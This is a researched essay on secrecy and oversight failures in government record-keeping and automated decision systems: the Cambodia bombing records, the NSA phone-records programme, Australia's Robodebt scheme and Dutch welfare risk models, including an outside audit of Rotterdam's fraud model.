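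The account from the hearings differs on where the falsification happened. According to Knight, the false coordinates were already in the report when it left Bien Hoa. Nobody had to tamper with a computer in Washington, because it would have stored and printed whatever it received. The officials who ordered the deception were not fooled by it, since they had the back channel. But Weizenbaum was right about other insiders. Anyone who relied on the ordinary files, up to the Secretary of the Air Force, would have got false information from a source they had every reason to trust. If the staff who prepared the March 1973 report used those files, they may have misled the Senate without knowing it.

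Weizenbaum took the word "slaves" for these officials from Admiral Thomas Moorer, Wheeler's successor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who had regretted that "we have become slaves to these damned computers". Moorer's complaint conveniently blamed computers for false entries that officers had arranged.

The correction does not undermine the book's broader argument. Weizenbaum held that many people had added to many large programs over the years, until nobody knew the rules the programs applied and the institutions using them could no longer do without them. In the preface, which the magazine Computers and People reprinted in 1976, he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them.

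Rosenberg (1980), one of Weizenbaum's students, defined incomprehensibility more carefully in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at MIT. Rosenberg argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on how people use it and what they need to understand about it. An airline's booking system may be clear to the clerks who use it and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Rosenberg counted the designers, users and maintenance staff as part of the system, along with the machines. A system is "functionally" incomprehensible if its users can't tell how its behaviour relates to the problem they think it is solving. Large systems tend to end up this way because so many people work on them for so long that no group understands the whole well enough to guarantee that it is reliable.

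Rosenberg mainly argued that people who use such systems have to trust them. A manager can't spend a week working out by hand what a computer does in minutes, so the manager must accept the result or do without it. Trust is more reasonable when users understand the theory behind a system, even if they know nothing about its code. Rosenberg's example was MACSYMA, a program that solved calculus problems. It was enormous, but a user who knew calculus could catch its mistakes. Without such a theory, Rosenberg wrote, belief in the system "reduces to faith", and responsibility for its decisions fades because nobody feels they made them.

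The Cambodia records don't fit this description, because anyone could understand them. An entry gave a date, a number of planes and a place, but the place was false. A system can be easy to understand and still mislead everyone who trusts it, so simpler software would not have helped. An outsider would have needed an independent check, such as a witness on the ground or a navigator willing to talk. The phone records programme is a much better example of what worried Rosenberg.

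### A secret reading of a public law

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This metadata shows details such as which number called which and when, but not what anyone said. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things*, the programme first ran on the president's authority alone. On 24 May 2006, at the government's request, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on surveillance requests in secret, approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The court's judges renewed the approval about every 90 days.

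Section 215 was a public law that allowed the FBI to ask the court for "tangible things", such as business records, if they were relevant to a terrorism investigation. Most readers would probably have imagined something like a suspect's hotel bill. The government argued that everybody's phone records were relevant, because analysts could not find a terrorist's unknown contacts without a complete archive to search. The court accepted this argument, but its interpretation was secret, so a citizen could have read the whole statute with a lawyer's help and still not have known what the government was using it to do. Critics call this "secret law".

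Nobody argued against the government in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. In the court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (August 2013), the judge noted that courts everywhere hear only the government when it asks for a search warrant or a wiretap. But a warrant usually concerns a particular suspect, who can challenge the search if the case comes to trial. Most of the people whose records the NSA held would never have a trial, and had no reason to suspect there was anything to challenge. The court had not set out its full legal reasoning before that opinion.

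Some members of Congress did know, and two of them, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall of the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to warn the public. In May 2011, as Congress debated whether to extend Section 215, Wyden said that when Americans found out how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". Secrecy rules prevented the senators from describing the interpretation, so listeners learned only that it existed. Congress extended the law that week.

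### What the NSA told the court

The court itself had been misinformed for most of this time. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), Judge Reggie Walton explained that the court would normally have refused the programme, because nearly all the records concerned people who were not under investigation. It had approved the programme because the government had stated under oath that the archive was vital to national security and had promised strict limits on the use of the data. The main limit was that analysts could search the archive only from a phone number for which they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism.

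On 15 January 2009, the Justice Department notified the court that the NSA had been breaking this limit. Every day, NSA software compared newly arrived phone records with an "alert list" of numbers and notified analysts of any match. The NSA had told the court that every number on the list met the standard of suspicion, but only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers did, or about 11 percent. The agency had also misstated the length of the list a few weeks earlier, reporting 27,090 numbers, a figure from a different table.

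General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, explained the error in a declaration attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of US* (2009). The court's orders restricted access to "archived data", which the NSA's engineers took to mean the database that analysts searched. The alert list worked on records that had not yet reached that database. The agency's lawyers approved the process but insisted that the standard apply to the archive. In August 2006 one of those lawyers drafted the first report to the court and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". Colleagues who knew how the list worked didn't correct the draft, and the NSA repeated the false description in every later report.

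Alexander denied that anyone had meant to mislead the court. Walton was not persuaded that the misunderstanding explained much, and wrote that the NSA's reading of "archived data" strained credulity. Under that reading, the NSA could choose whether to obey the limit, because it decided when and where to archive the records.

In the best-known sentence of the affair, which Walton quotes, Alexander also said in his declaration that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the programme's system architecture, and that this had probably contributed to the mistake. When the government released the papers in 2013, the Press Herald described a surveillance apparatus so complex that nobody fully comprehended it, but Alexander was describing the architecture of only one programme. Probably no single person understands every part of an airliner either, but airlines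 fly them safely because engineers check how the parts fit together. At the NSA, engineers knew how the alert list worked and lawyers knew what the court had ordered, but Alexander conceded that they had never established what each of them meant by the terms in the report.

Over five days in April 2008, 31 NSA analysts searched the court-controlled records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained the analysts and changed the software so that they had to deliberately switch on access to these records. One analyst failed to install the new version. Two others then made unapproved searches from 280 numbers, despite the training and the new software. Walton concluded that the NSA had violated the safeguards so often that this part of the programme had "never functioned effectively".

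The U.S. government's *Report of the US* (2009) dates the shutdown of the alert process to 24 January, nine days after the court was first notified. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)'s *Order from the Foreign Intelligence Court* (2013) summarises the court's ruling that, from March, the NSA had to ask its permission for each search, except in an emergency that threatened lives. The NSA could continue to collect the records.

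The agency also tried to understand its own system. For the NSA's *Business Records FISA Review* (2013), written in 2009 and kept secret for four years, technical, legal and intelligence staff diagrammed how the data moved from beginning to end and examined each component. People could therefore understand the system, so its opacity was standard and not deep in Müller's terms. But there were still surprises in the summer of 2009, when, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government told the court that the NSA had put some search results into a database that other intelligence agencies could open.

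The court had no independent way to check what it was told. Its judges read regular reports and asked questions, but everything they knew about the system came from the agency they were supervising. Walton admitted that the court had to rely heavily on the government to monitor the programme, and wrote that it no longer trusted the government to do this.

Walton also asked whether the programme was worth it. The government cited 275 reports that the NSA had sent to the FBI over nearly three years, and the three preliminary investigations that followed. Walton did not find the mere opening of an investigation particularly significant. The Justice Department sent the case papers, including the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Preliminary Notice of Compliance Incident* (2009), to congressional committees that March. The public did not learn of any of this for another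 four years.

### The leak and the reform

As with Cambodia, an early newspaper story was largely correct and had little effect. In May 2006, two weeks before the court's first order, USA Today reported that the NSA was building a huge database of Americans' calls with the help of phone companies. Two of the companies denied taking part, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm their involvement. Officials could still avoid the subject in March 2013, when Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and added, "not wittingly".

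On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied it along with many other documents. The order carried a judge's signature, which made it harder to dismiss than an anonymous source's account, and the government confirmed the programme the next day. In September the government released the papers from 2009, which revealed the NSA's false reports to the court. The public learned about those reports only because of a leak about something else.

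The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, published its report on the programme in January 2014. Its members had access to classified information and could question officials, so they could test the claims made for the programme from outside it. They found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Three of the five members also concluded that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for the programme, while the other two disagreed. Judges on the secret court had approved the programme dozens of times after hearing arguments only from the government.

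In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the next month. Under the Act, phone companies kept the records, and the government had to request those connected to a specific term, such as a phone number. The Act also allowed the secret court to hear outside lawyers and required the government to publish the court's significant opinions, at least in summary. These changes did more to address secret law than the complexity of the surveillance systems. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of call records because phone companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive, and it shut down the reduced programme soon afterwards.

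### Why freedom of information law exposed neither

Laws that give people a right to see government records are much older than either programme. Sweden passed the first in 1766, when its Freedom of the Press Act abolished most censorship and allowed people to read and print official documents. The US Freedom of Information Act, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in 1966, lets anyone ask a federal agency for a record and sue if the agency refuses. But it exempts classified information about defence and foreign policy. That exemption covered both programmes and would also cover a classified AI system. In January 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not examine whether an agency had rightly classified a document. Congress gave them that power in 1974, after the bombing had become public.

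A right to see records is also of limited use when people don't know what to ask for or when the records are false. Knight had burned the true strike reports, and if a journalist had obtained the ones that survived, they would have supported the cover story. In the phone records case, campaigners at least had the senators' hints. In 2011 the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another civil liberties group, sued for documents about the secret interpretation of Section 215. Their litigation led the government to release Walton's March 2009 order on 10 September 2013, three months after Snowden's leak. The Act helped to reveal details of the program after the government had acknowledged that it existed.

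### How long it took

The table counts from the first bombing raid in March 1969 and from the court's first approval of the phone records programme in May 2006.

| What happened | Time since the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Cambodia** | | |
| Beecher's newspaper story | 7 weeks | Wiretaps on officials; the secret held |
| Knight's letter to a senator | 3 years 9 months | Gave the Senate a witness |
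| Senate hearings | 4 years 4 months | Official admission and documents |
| **Phone records** | | |
| Justice Department's notice to the court | 2 years 8 months | Tighter limits, in secret |
| Wyden's warning in the Senate | 5 years | Congress extended the law |
| Snowden's leak | 7 years | Government confirmed the programme |
| Oversight board's report | 7 years 8 months | Found little benefit and, by a majority, no adequate legal basis |
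| USA Freedom Act | 9 years | Ended bulk collection that November |

The phone surveillance programme actually began in 2001, and the public waited more than eleven years for Snowden's documents. The Cambodia hearings came after a shorter wait, but the secret raids had already ended three years before. Reports to the proper authorities worked fastest at the NSA, where the Justice Department's notice led to the shutdown of the alert list within days, but the public learned nothing from such reports. Warnings and newspaper stories without proof achieved almost nothing. Officials admitted the truth only when they faced a witness who had taken part or a document they couldn't disown.

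Both times, that evidence came from somebody who had access to the secret through their job. The deception over Cambodia depended on Knight, a major at a radar station, to burn the papers, and his conscience led him to write to a senator. If software had redirected the planes and filed the reports, there might have been nobody to write that letter. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of loss when AI replaces officials. Software might also have kept a log of every change of target, which would have been harder to dispute than one man's memory. But the log would have helped only if nobody had instructed the software to delete it and somebody outside the secret had been allowed to read it.

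## Australia's Robodebt scheme

The Australian government openly included Robodebt in its 2015 budget, and ministers promoted it as a way to save money. From July 2015 to November 2019, officials used it to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of people who had claimed welfare benefits. Many owed nothing, and the method behind the demands was unlawful. Government lawyers had warned about this before the scheme began, but the public learned the details of their warning only through the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland.

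The Department of Human Services paid welfare benefits and ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law.

### How averaging produced false debts

The Department of Human Services wanted to find people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. Claimants reported their income every fortnight, because the law based each fortnight's payment on what they earned in that fortnight. But the department checked these reports against annual totals from the tax office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps. The department spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, it asked the person to prove their reports were correct. If they couldn't, it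 demanded money back.

A simplified, invented example shows how averaging annual income could create a false debt. A woman earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. Then her job ends, and for the other 13 fortnights of the year she earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$100. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But dividing her annual income of A$13,000 by 26 assigns A$500 to every fortnight, including those in which she had no work. That is A$400 above the threshold, so she appears to have been overpaid by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit, which adds up to a false debt of A$2,600.

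The department couldn't tell from an annual total whether someone had been honest. The table compares three people who each earned A$13,000, spent 13 fortnights on the benefit and reported no earnings for those fortnights.

| When the person earned the money | True overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 in each fortnight off benefit | A$0 | A$2,600 |
| A$500 in every fortnight of the year | A$2,600 | A$2,600 |
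| A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit | A$5,850 | A$2,600 |

Income averaging gives the right answer only for people with a steady income, and it undercharges those who concealed the most. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits don't work regular full-time hours. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford recalls warning about the method in 2017 and thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

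Human Services had evidence before Robodebt began that averaging income produced inaccurate debts. A government summary of Holmes's report describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95 percent of the debts that the department's staff calculated by averaging differed from the amounts they worked out by hand. Officials had occasionally averaged income before Robodebt, usually with the claimant's agreement and some other evidence that their pay had been regular. Under the scheme, they did it on a huge scale and without that evidence.

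The calculation was a division by 26, so nobody needed to understand machine learning to see the mistake. Of Burrell's three sources of opacity, secrecy mattered far more here than the complexity of the software. At every stage, some officials knew how the department calculated the debts and why this might be illegal, and they could have explained both in a few minutes to anyone who asked.

### The warning that Cabinet didn't get

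Social Services sought legal advice on the plan in 2014. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the department's lawyers advised in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". A former director at the department told the Royal Commission that the advice was "black and white", according to SBS. Holmes found no evidence that Social Services passed the advice on at the time, but in January 2015 its officials told Human Services that the plan conflicted with the law.

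Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft brief for the minister, Scott Morrison. The brief that Morrison signed on 20 February still mentioned a need for new legislation, but a reader could easily have missed that averaging was the reason. The next month, the departments put the proposal to the Cabinet committee that approves spending. The submission did not mention averaging or the legal problem, and it included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it on 25 March. Holmes concluded that members who had not helped to develop the proposal were likely to be misled.

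Later ministers knew more about the method but little about the legal advice. Christian Porter, the social services minister in early 2017, knew that the scheme used averaging but had never seen the advice. Officials told Michael Keenan, who became human services minister that December, that the legal basis was "sound". Holmes didn't accept that this excused them. By 2017 newspapers were reporting many complaints about false debts, and either minister could have demanded the legal advice.

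### Claimants, staff and the tribunal

Claimants were best placed to check the department's figures because they knew what they had earned. But Human Services pursued overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and few people keep payslips from a casual job they left five years ago. In the 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of the people the department tried to contact did not respond. Under the scheme, the department could use the average when someone did not respond.

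A claimant like the woman in the example would have known that the government wanted A$2,600. She might have suspected a mistake without realising that the department had counted her as earning wages in fortnights when she had no job. She also could not have known that thousands of other people had the same complaint, at least until journalists and campaigners began collecting their stories in late 2016. Some who spoke publicly soon regretted it, and Holmes found that Alan Tudge, then the human services minister, had abused his power by using information about claimants in the media to discourage criticism.

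Staff also noticed the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process did not collect enough information to calculate debts properly. In January 2017 she emailed the head of the department, and Holmes found that the head had failed to engage with her concerns. Taylor's position was like Major Knight's at the radar station in Vietnam, except that newspapers had already described the fault she was reporting.

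Claimants who appealed could eventually reach the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, a later minister for government services, told parliament that the tribunal had begun questioning the legal basis for averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it didn't provide enough evidence of a debt. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that Carney later called it "a simple issue".

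The department did not appeal against the ruling, but it kept averaging other people's incomes. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its rulings. The tribunal did not publish rulings made at Carney's level, so other claimants and their lawyers couldn't use them. Carney understood the law but could decide only the case before him, and he had no way of knowing that the government's own lawyers had reached much the same conclusion in 2014.

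Even the official in charge of appeals at Human Services, Elizabeth Bundy, had not read Carney's ruling. In The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), Bundy explains that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Her explanation resembles Rost's opacity through complexity, where overseers have more material than they can review, but her branch had already picked out the cases that concerned Robodebt and sent summaries of them to the department's chief lawyer in April and May 2017.

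Carney finally attracted attention with an academic article in April 2018. The article strengthened the doubts of Kristin Lumley, an official at Social Services, and that July the department asked a private law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. The firm's August draft cast doubt on the scheme's legality. Social Services paid for the draft but never had it finalised, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

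### How officials misled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, began examining Robodebt in January 2017. Investigators met officials from both departments on 16 January. The officials from Social Services knew about the 2014 legal advice but didn't mention it. In February, the Ombudsman's office asked them for any legal advice on averaging, and they sent only a new opinion that supported the scheme. Holmes found that the lawyer who wrote it, one of those who had advised against averaging in 2014, had been under pressure from colleagues.

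Human Services then separately gave the Ombudsman's office the brief that Morrison had signed, which contradicted this account by referring to new legislation. The investigators asked Social Services to explain. On 1 March, officials sent them the 2014 advice along with the new opinion, and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the plan to deal with the legal concerns. They also withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the 2014 advice concerned essentially the same scheme.

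The head of Social Services assured the Ombudsman in writing that the scheme complied with the law, without having checked. The Ombudsman gave this assurance considerable weight and published it with the report in April. Both departments then cited the report as evidence that Robodebt was lawful. The Ombudsman had relied on the government's account of its own conduct, much as the American surveillance court had relied on the NSA's. But while the judges could not have inspected the NSA's software, any independent lawyer could have determined from the published statute whether averaging was legal. Peter Hanks, a prominent barrister, argued at a conference in July 2017 that the scheme was unlawful, without having seen any of the secret advice.

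In 2019 the Ombudsman's office drafted a second report with a section on legality. The new head of Human Services objected and wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain". The Ombudsman removed the section on 13 March. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised the department that a claimant suing over averaging had a good chance of winning.

### The lawsuits that ended averaging

The claimant was Madeleine Masterton, who had sued the government in the Federal Court in February 2019. Five days after she filed, Human Services recalculated her debt. Holmes concluded that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was legal. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, sued in June.

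Masterton's case led officials to seek an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, although they took five months to prepare the request. The opinion, which arrived on 24 September, concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The minister, Stuart Robert, heard about it five weeks later. On 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. On 27 November the government conceded Amato's case, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid.

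A court case worked because it forced the government to either defend averaging before a judge or give it up. After Carney's 2017 ruling, officials could accept defeat in that one case and carry on with all the others. The practice lasted four years and four months, almost exactly the time from the first secret raid on Cambodia to the Senate hearings.

### What it cost, and who answered for it

In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first settlement of a class action over the scheme. He wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$750 million of this from nearly 400,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*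 gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims but does not define who counts as a victim.

Evidence from the Royal Commission led to a second settlement in 2025. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share A$475 million, with payments due before the end of 2026. Money cannot make up for all the harm. The mothers of two young men who had received debt notices told Holmes their sons had died by suicide, and she was confident there had been other such deaths.

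In her July 2023 report, Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She described dishonesty and collusion to hide that the scheme had no legal basis, and criticised the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other watchdogs for failing to stop it. Holmes could establish much more than these bodies had because a royal commission can compel people to give evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses.

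Freedom of information requests achieved far less. In 2017, Justin Warren, a technology expert, asked for documents about the scheme's origins. The Grata Fund, which supports public interest lawsuits, reports that the tribunal eventually ordered the release of one of the 12 documents still in dispute. Australian law exempts Cabinet papers from such requests. Holmes proposed abolishing the exemption, but the government refused.

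Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The anti-corruption commission decided in 2024 not to investigate, and reversed that decision only after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest. It then held its hearings in private. The sealed chapter's findings became public in March 2026, almost three years after Holmes completed it, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

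The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions made at its hearings could not have been used in court and the remaining evidence was too weak for a criminal case.

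It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison, who was prime minister when averaging ended. Holmes had found that Morrison failed to ask an obvious question and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) maintains that the new report disproves this. Two official inquiries had access to much of the same evidence, but what a minister understood about a page of simple arithmetic is still disputed.

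### What Australian agencies disclose now

In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a review of what agencies disclose about automated decisions. The office identified 64 laws that allow computers to make decisions, and 23 agencies that may use computers this way. One of the earliest provisions, from 2001, covers any decision under social security law. That provision could not have made Robodebt lawful, because a computer has to calculate income by the same legal rules as an official.

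In October 2025, the reviewers searched each agency's website, its statement about AI and the information it must publish under the Freedom of Information Act. They wanted to see whether a member of the public could find out from fairly simple searches if the agency automated decisions. When an agency disclosed nothing, they looked for outside evidence, such as news reports. They did not ask the agencies. Their ratings were as follows.

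| Rating | What it means | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Better practice | Discloses automated decisions and clearly explains what they are or how it makes them | 0 |
| Positive practice | Discloses automated decisions without a clear explanation | 4 |
| Partial reference | Mentions the subject without confirming that it automates decisions | 9 |
| No reference | Discloses nothing, but outside evidence suggests that it automates decisions | 1 |
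| No evidence of use | Discloses nothing, and reviewers found no outside evidence | 9 |

Press accounts have quoted several percentages from the review that measure different things. Four agencies, or 17 percent of the total, disclosed automated decisions, and ten, or 43 percent, did not mention them. For 17 agencies, or 74 percent, the OAIC could not establish any use of automated decisions from the agencies' own information or outside sources. Some of these agencies may never have used their power to automate, so the figure does not show that they are hiding anything. The OAIC counted another two agencies, or 9 percent, as likely to automate decisions without disclosing it, although its detailed results list outside evidence for three.

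Some of the undisclosed uses are probably harmless. One regulator's online portal, for example, uses software to calculate fees. This appears in an official note on the legislation but not on the regulator's website. Even the four agencies that disclosed automated decisions, including the tax office and Services Australia (the successor to Human Services), did not make clear how they used them. None of the 23 agencies had published a policy on automated decisions.

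The OAIC recommended that agencies publish four things:

- the law that lets them automate decisions, and whether they use it;
- the kinds of technology involved, including simple calculators as well as AI;
- a list of the decisions they automate, with examples that people can understand;
- any policy on when and how they automate.

Together these would amount to something like an algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems a government uses. They would have helped a Robodebt claimant only if the examples had included averaging. A true but general statement such as "We use data matching to check your income" would not have helped. Holmes's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had gone further, recommending that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts and that the government consider giving some body the power to audit them. An expert who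 had seen the rule could have applied it to the example of the woman whose income differed between the two halves of the year, and found the false debt before the government sent the first letter.

The Australian Government accepted all 56 formal recommendations, at least in principle, in its *Government Response* (2023). More than two years later, when the OAIC published its review, the Attorney-General's Department was still working on the promised legal framework. A separate change to privacy law, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will require organisations to state in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. Wright (2026), in *No more Robodebt*, reports that a member of parliament introduced a bill in September to require transparency, human oversight and a right of review for the government's automated decisions.

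## Dutch welfare risk scores and the public algorithm register

Dutch tax and welfare offices used risk scores, which rank people by how likely they seem to have claimed too much. These were harder to check than a Robodebt demand, which a claimant could have checked with a calculator and old payslips. A high score helped determine whom officials investigated. It didn't take away anyone's money by itself, but for some families the investigation was ruinous.

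### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards childcare costs. From 2013 it used a machine learning model to choose which claims to check. The model was trained on earlier claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It scored new claims and changes to existing ones, and officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand. One input was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority condemned the use of this input as discriminatory.

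Amnesty International investigated the model in 2021 and found that officials who received a high-scoring claim were given no information about why it had scored highly. Parents received requests for paperwork, and then a letter stopping the benefit or demanding repayment, often without learning which document the office thought was missing. Some parents eventually obtained their files, but officials had blacked out many of the pages.

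The repayment demands were large because the tax authority read the law as all or nothing. A parent who lacked proof of payment for a small part of the childcare bill could have to repay the whole year's benefit, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. DutchNews.nl's *Warning over use of risk profiling to detect crime, fraud and debt* (2021) reports that the authorities wrongly targeted and blacklisted many people who had made small administrative errors.

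It is uncertain how much of this the model caused. DutchNews.nl (2024) gives algorithms a central role, while Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, considers the extent of the model's role unclear. Officials also targeted whole groups without it. In 2014 they stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected the childminding agency the families used. A parent picked at random would have faced the same all-or-nothing rule. Explaining the score would have shown parents why officials had checked them, but not why they could lose a year's benefit over one missing receipt.

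The affair came out slowly. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up the cases of families from the childminding agency, and the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws then pursued the story, as did two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, had written in March 2017 that the authority had treated the families wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow her advice, which became public only in 2020.

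That December, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned on 15 January 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

### The secret risk model in SyRI

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) let government bodies combine their files on people and search them for signs of benefit or tax fraud. It was separate from the childcare model, although *AI in Public Sector*, from the newsletter AI Equilibrium, treats the court ruling against SyRI as a ruling on that model. Civil rights groups sued the state over SyRI, and The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside the 17 categories the law allowed.

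The state outlined the method in court. Each sign of possible fraud earned points, and rarer signs earned more. If the total passed a fixed cut-off, analysts reviewed the case and could issue a "risk report". One suspicious combination was receiving both welfare as a single householder and a healthcare allowance meant for married couples. But the state refused to disclose the full model, because people could then adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore couldn't tell whether SyRI simply compared files, as the state said.

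The people whose data SyRI analysed knew less about it than the judges did. The state announced each project in the Government Gazette, but it had no duty to tell people that it had analysed their data or issued a risk report about them. A report could stay on a register for two years, and the police could learn of it on request. Because of this secrecy, two writers who sued couldn't show that SyRI had processed any data about them, and the court refused to hear their claims. The organisations could continue because Dutch law lets them sue on behalf of a general interest.

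The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that officials could use risk profiles in principle. But in February 2020 it ruled that the SyRI law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". People couldn't defend themselves against a risk report or confirm that officials had handled their data properly. Nobody outside the state could check for discrimination either, which worried the judges because the state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. They also objected that no independent body reviewed beforehand whether a project needed so much data.

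The law no longer had binding effect, according to The Hague District Court's summary of its ruling, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. The ruling removed the basis for the whole system, whereas Terry Carney's ruling on Robodebt had settled only one person's debt. The state did not appeal. But the judges didn't require governments to publish every risk model, and they left open the possibility that other legal safeguards could compensate for keeping one secret.

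### Inside Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years trying to obtain the model, through information requests and negotiation. The city handed over the code, the list of inputs and the trained model. It withheld the training data to protect people's privacy and sent charts of the data instead, but the journalists found the real records, without names, in the file that displayed the charts.

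The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which used up to nine questions about a person to assign a value. Each new tree was trained to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. The model combined the trees' values into a score between 0 and 1. The city selected the people with the highest scores, an average of 1,000 a year. Some only had to show documents, while others received home visits from investigators who reportedly counted toothbrushes.

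A person can follow one such tree but not 500 together, so this is a case of Burrell's third source of opacity, the complexity of learned models. The journalists therefore tested the model by running it. They first compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women, and this showed which group the model flagged more often. Then they made two copies of the data, changing only gender, which they set to male for everyone in one copy and female for everyone in the other. This showed whether gender itself made the difference.

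With everything else equal, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as those with good Dutch. Parents made up a much larger share of the high-risk group than of the data as a whole, but the second test showed that this was due mostly to factors that often go with parenthood, such as a past relationship, and little to having a child. The profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as that of a single Dutch man.

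Age affected the risk score more than any other input, and younger people received higher scores. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880.

The model was also bad at finding fraud. By the city's own evaluation, it was only 50 percent more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks found a breach of the rules, including honest mistakes, in about 21 percent of cases, so even by the city's figure, most people the model flagged would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the results for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

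Officials didn't fully understand their own data either. The records gave many people's language as "0", a code the city admitted it couldn't explain, and the model flagged these people unusually often. The city's programmers had written a test for bias, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city said that other internal assessments later revealed bias it couldn't remove, and it stopped using the model in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's article credits the journalists with forcing this decision, but they published in 2023, so their work told the public how the model had treated people only after the city had stopped using it.

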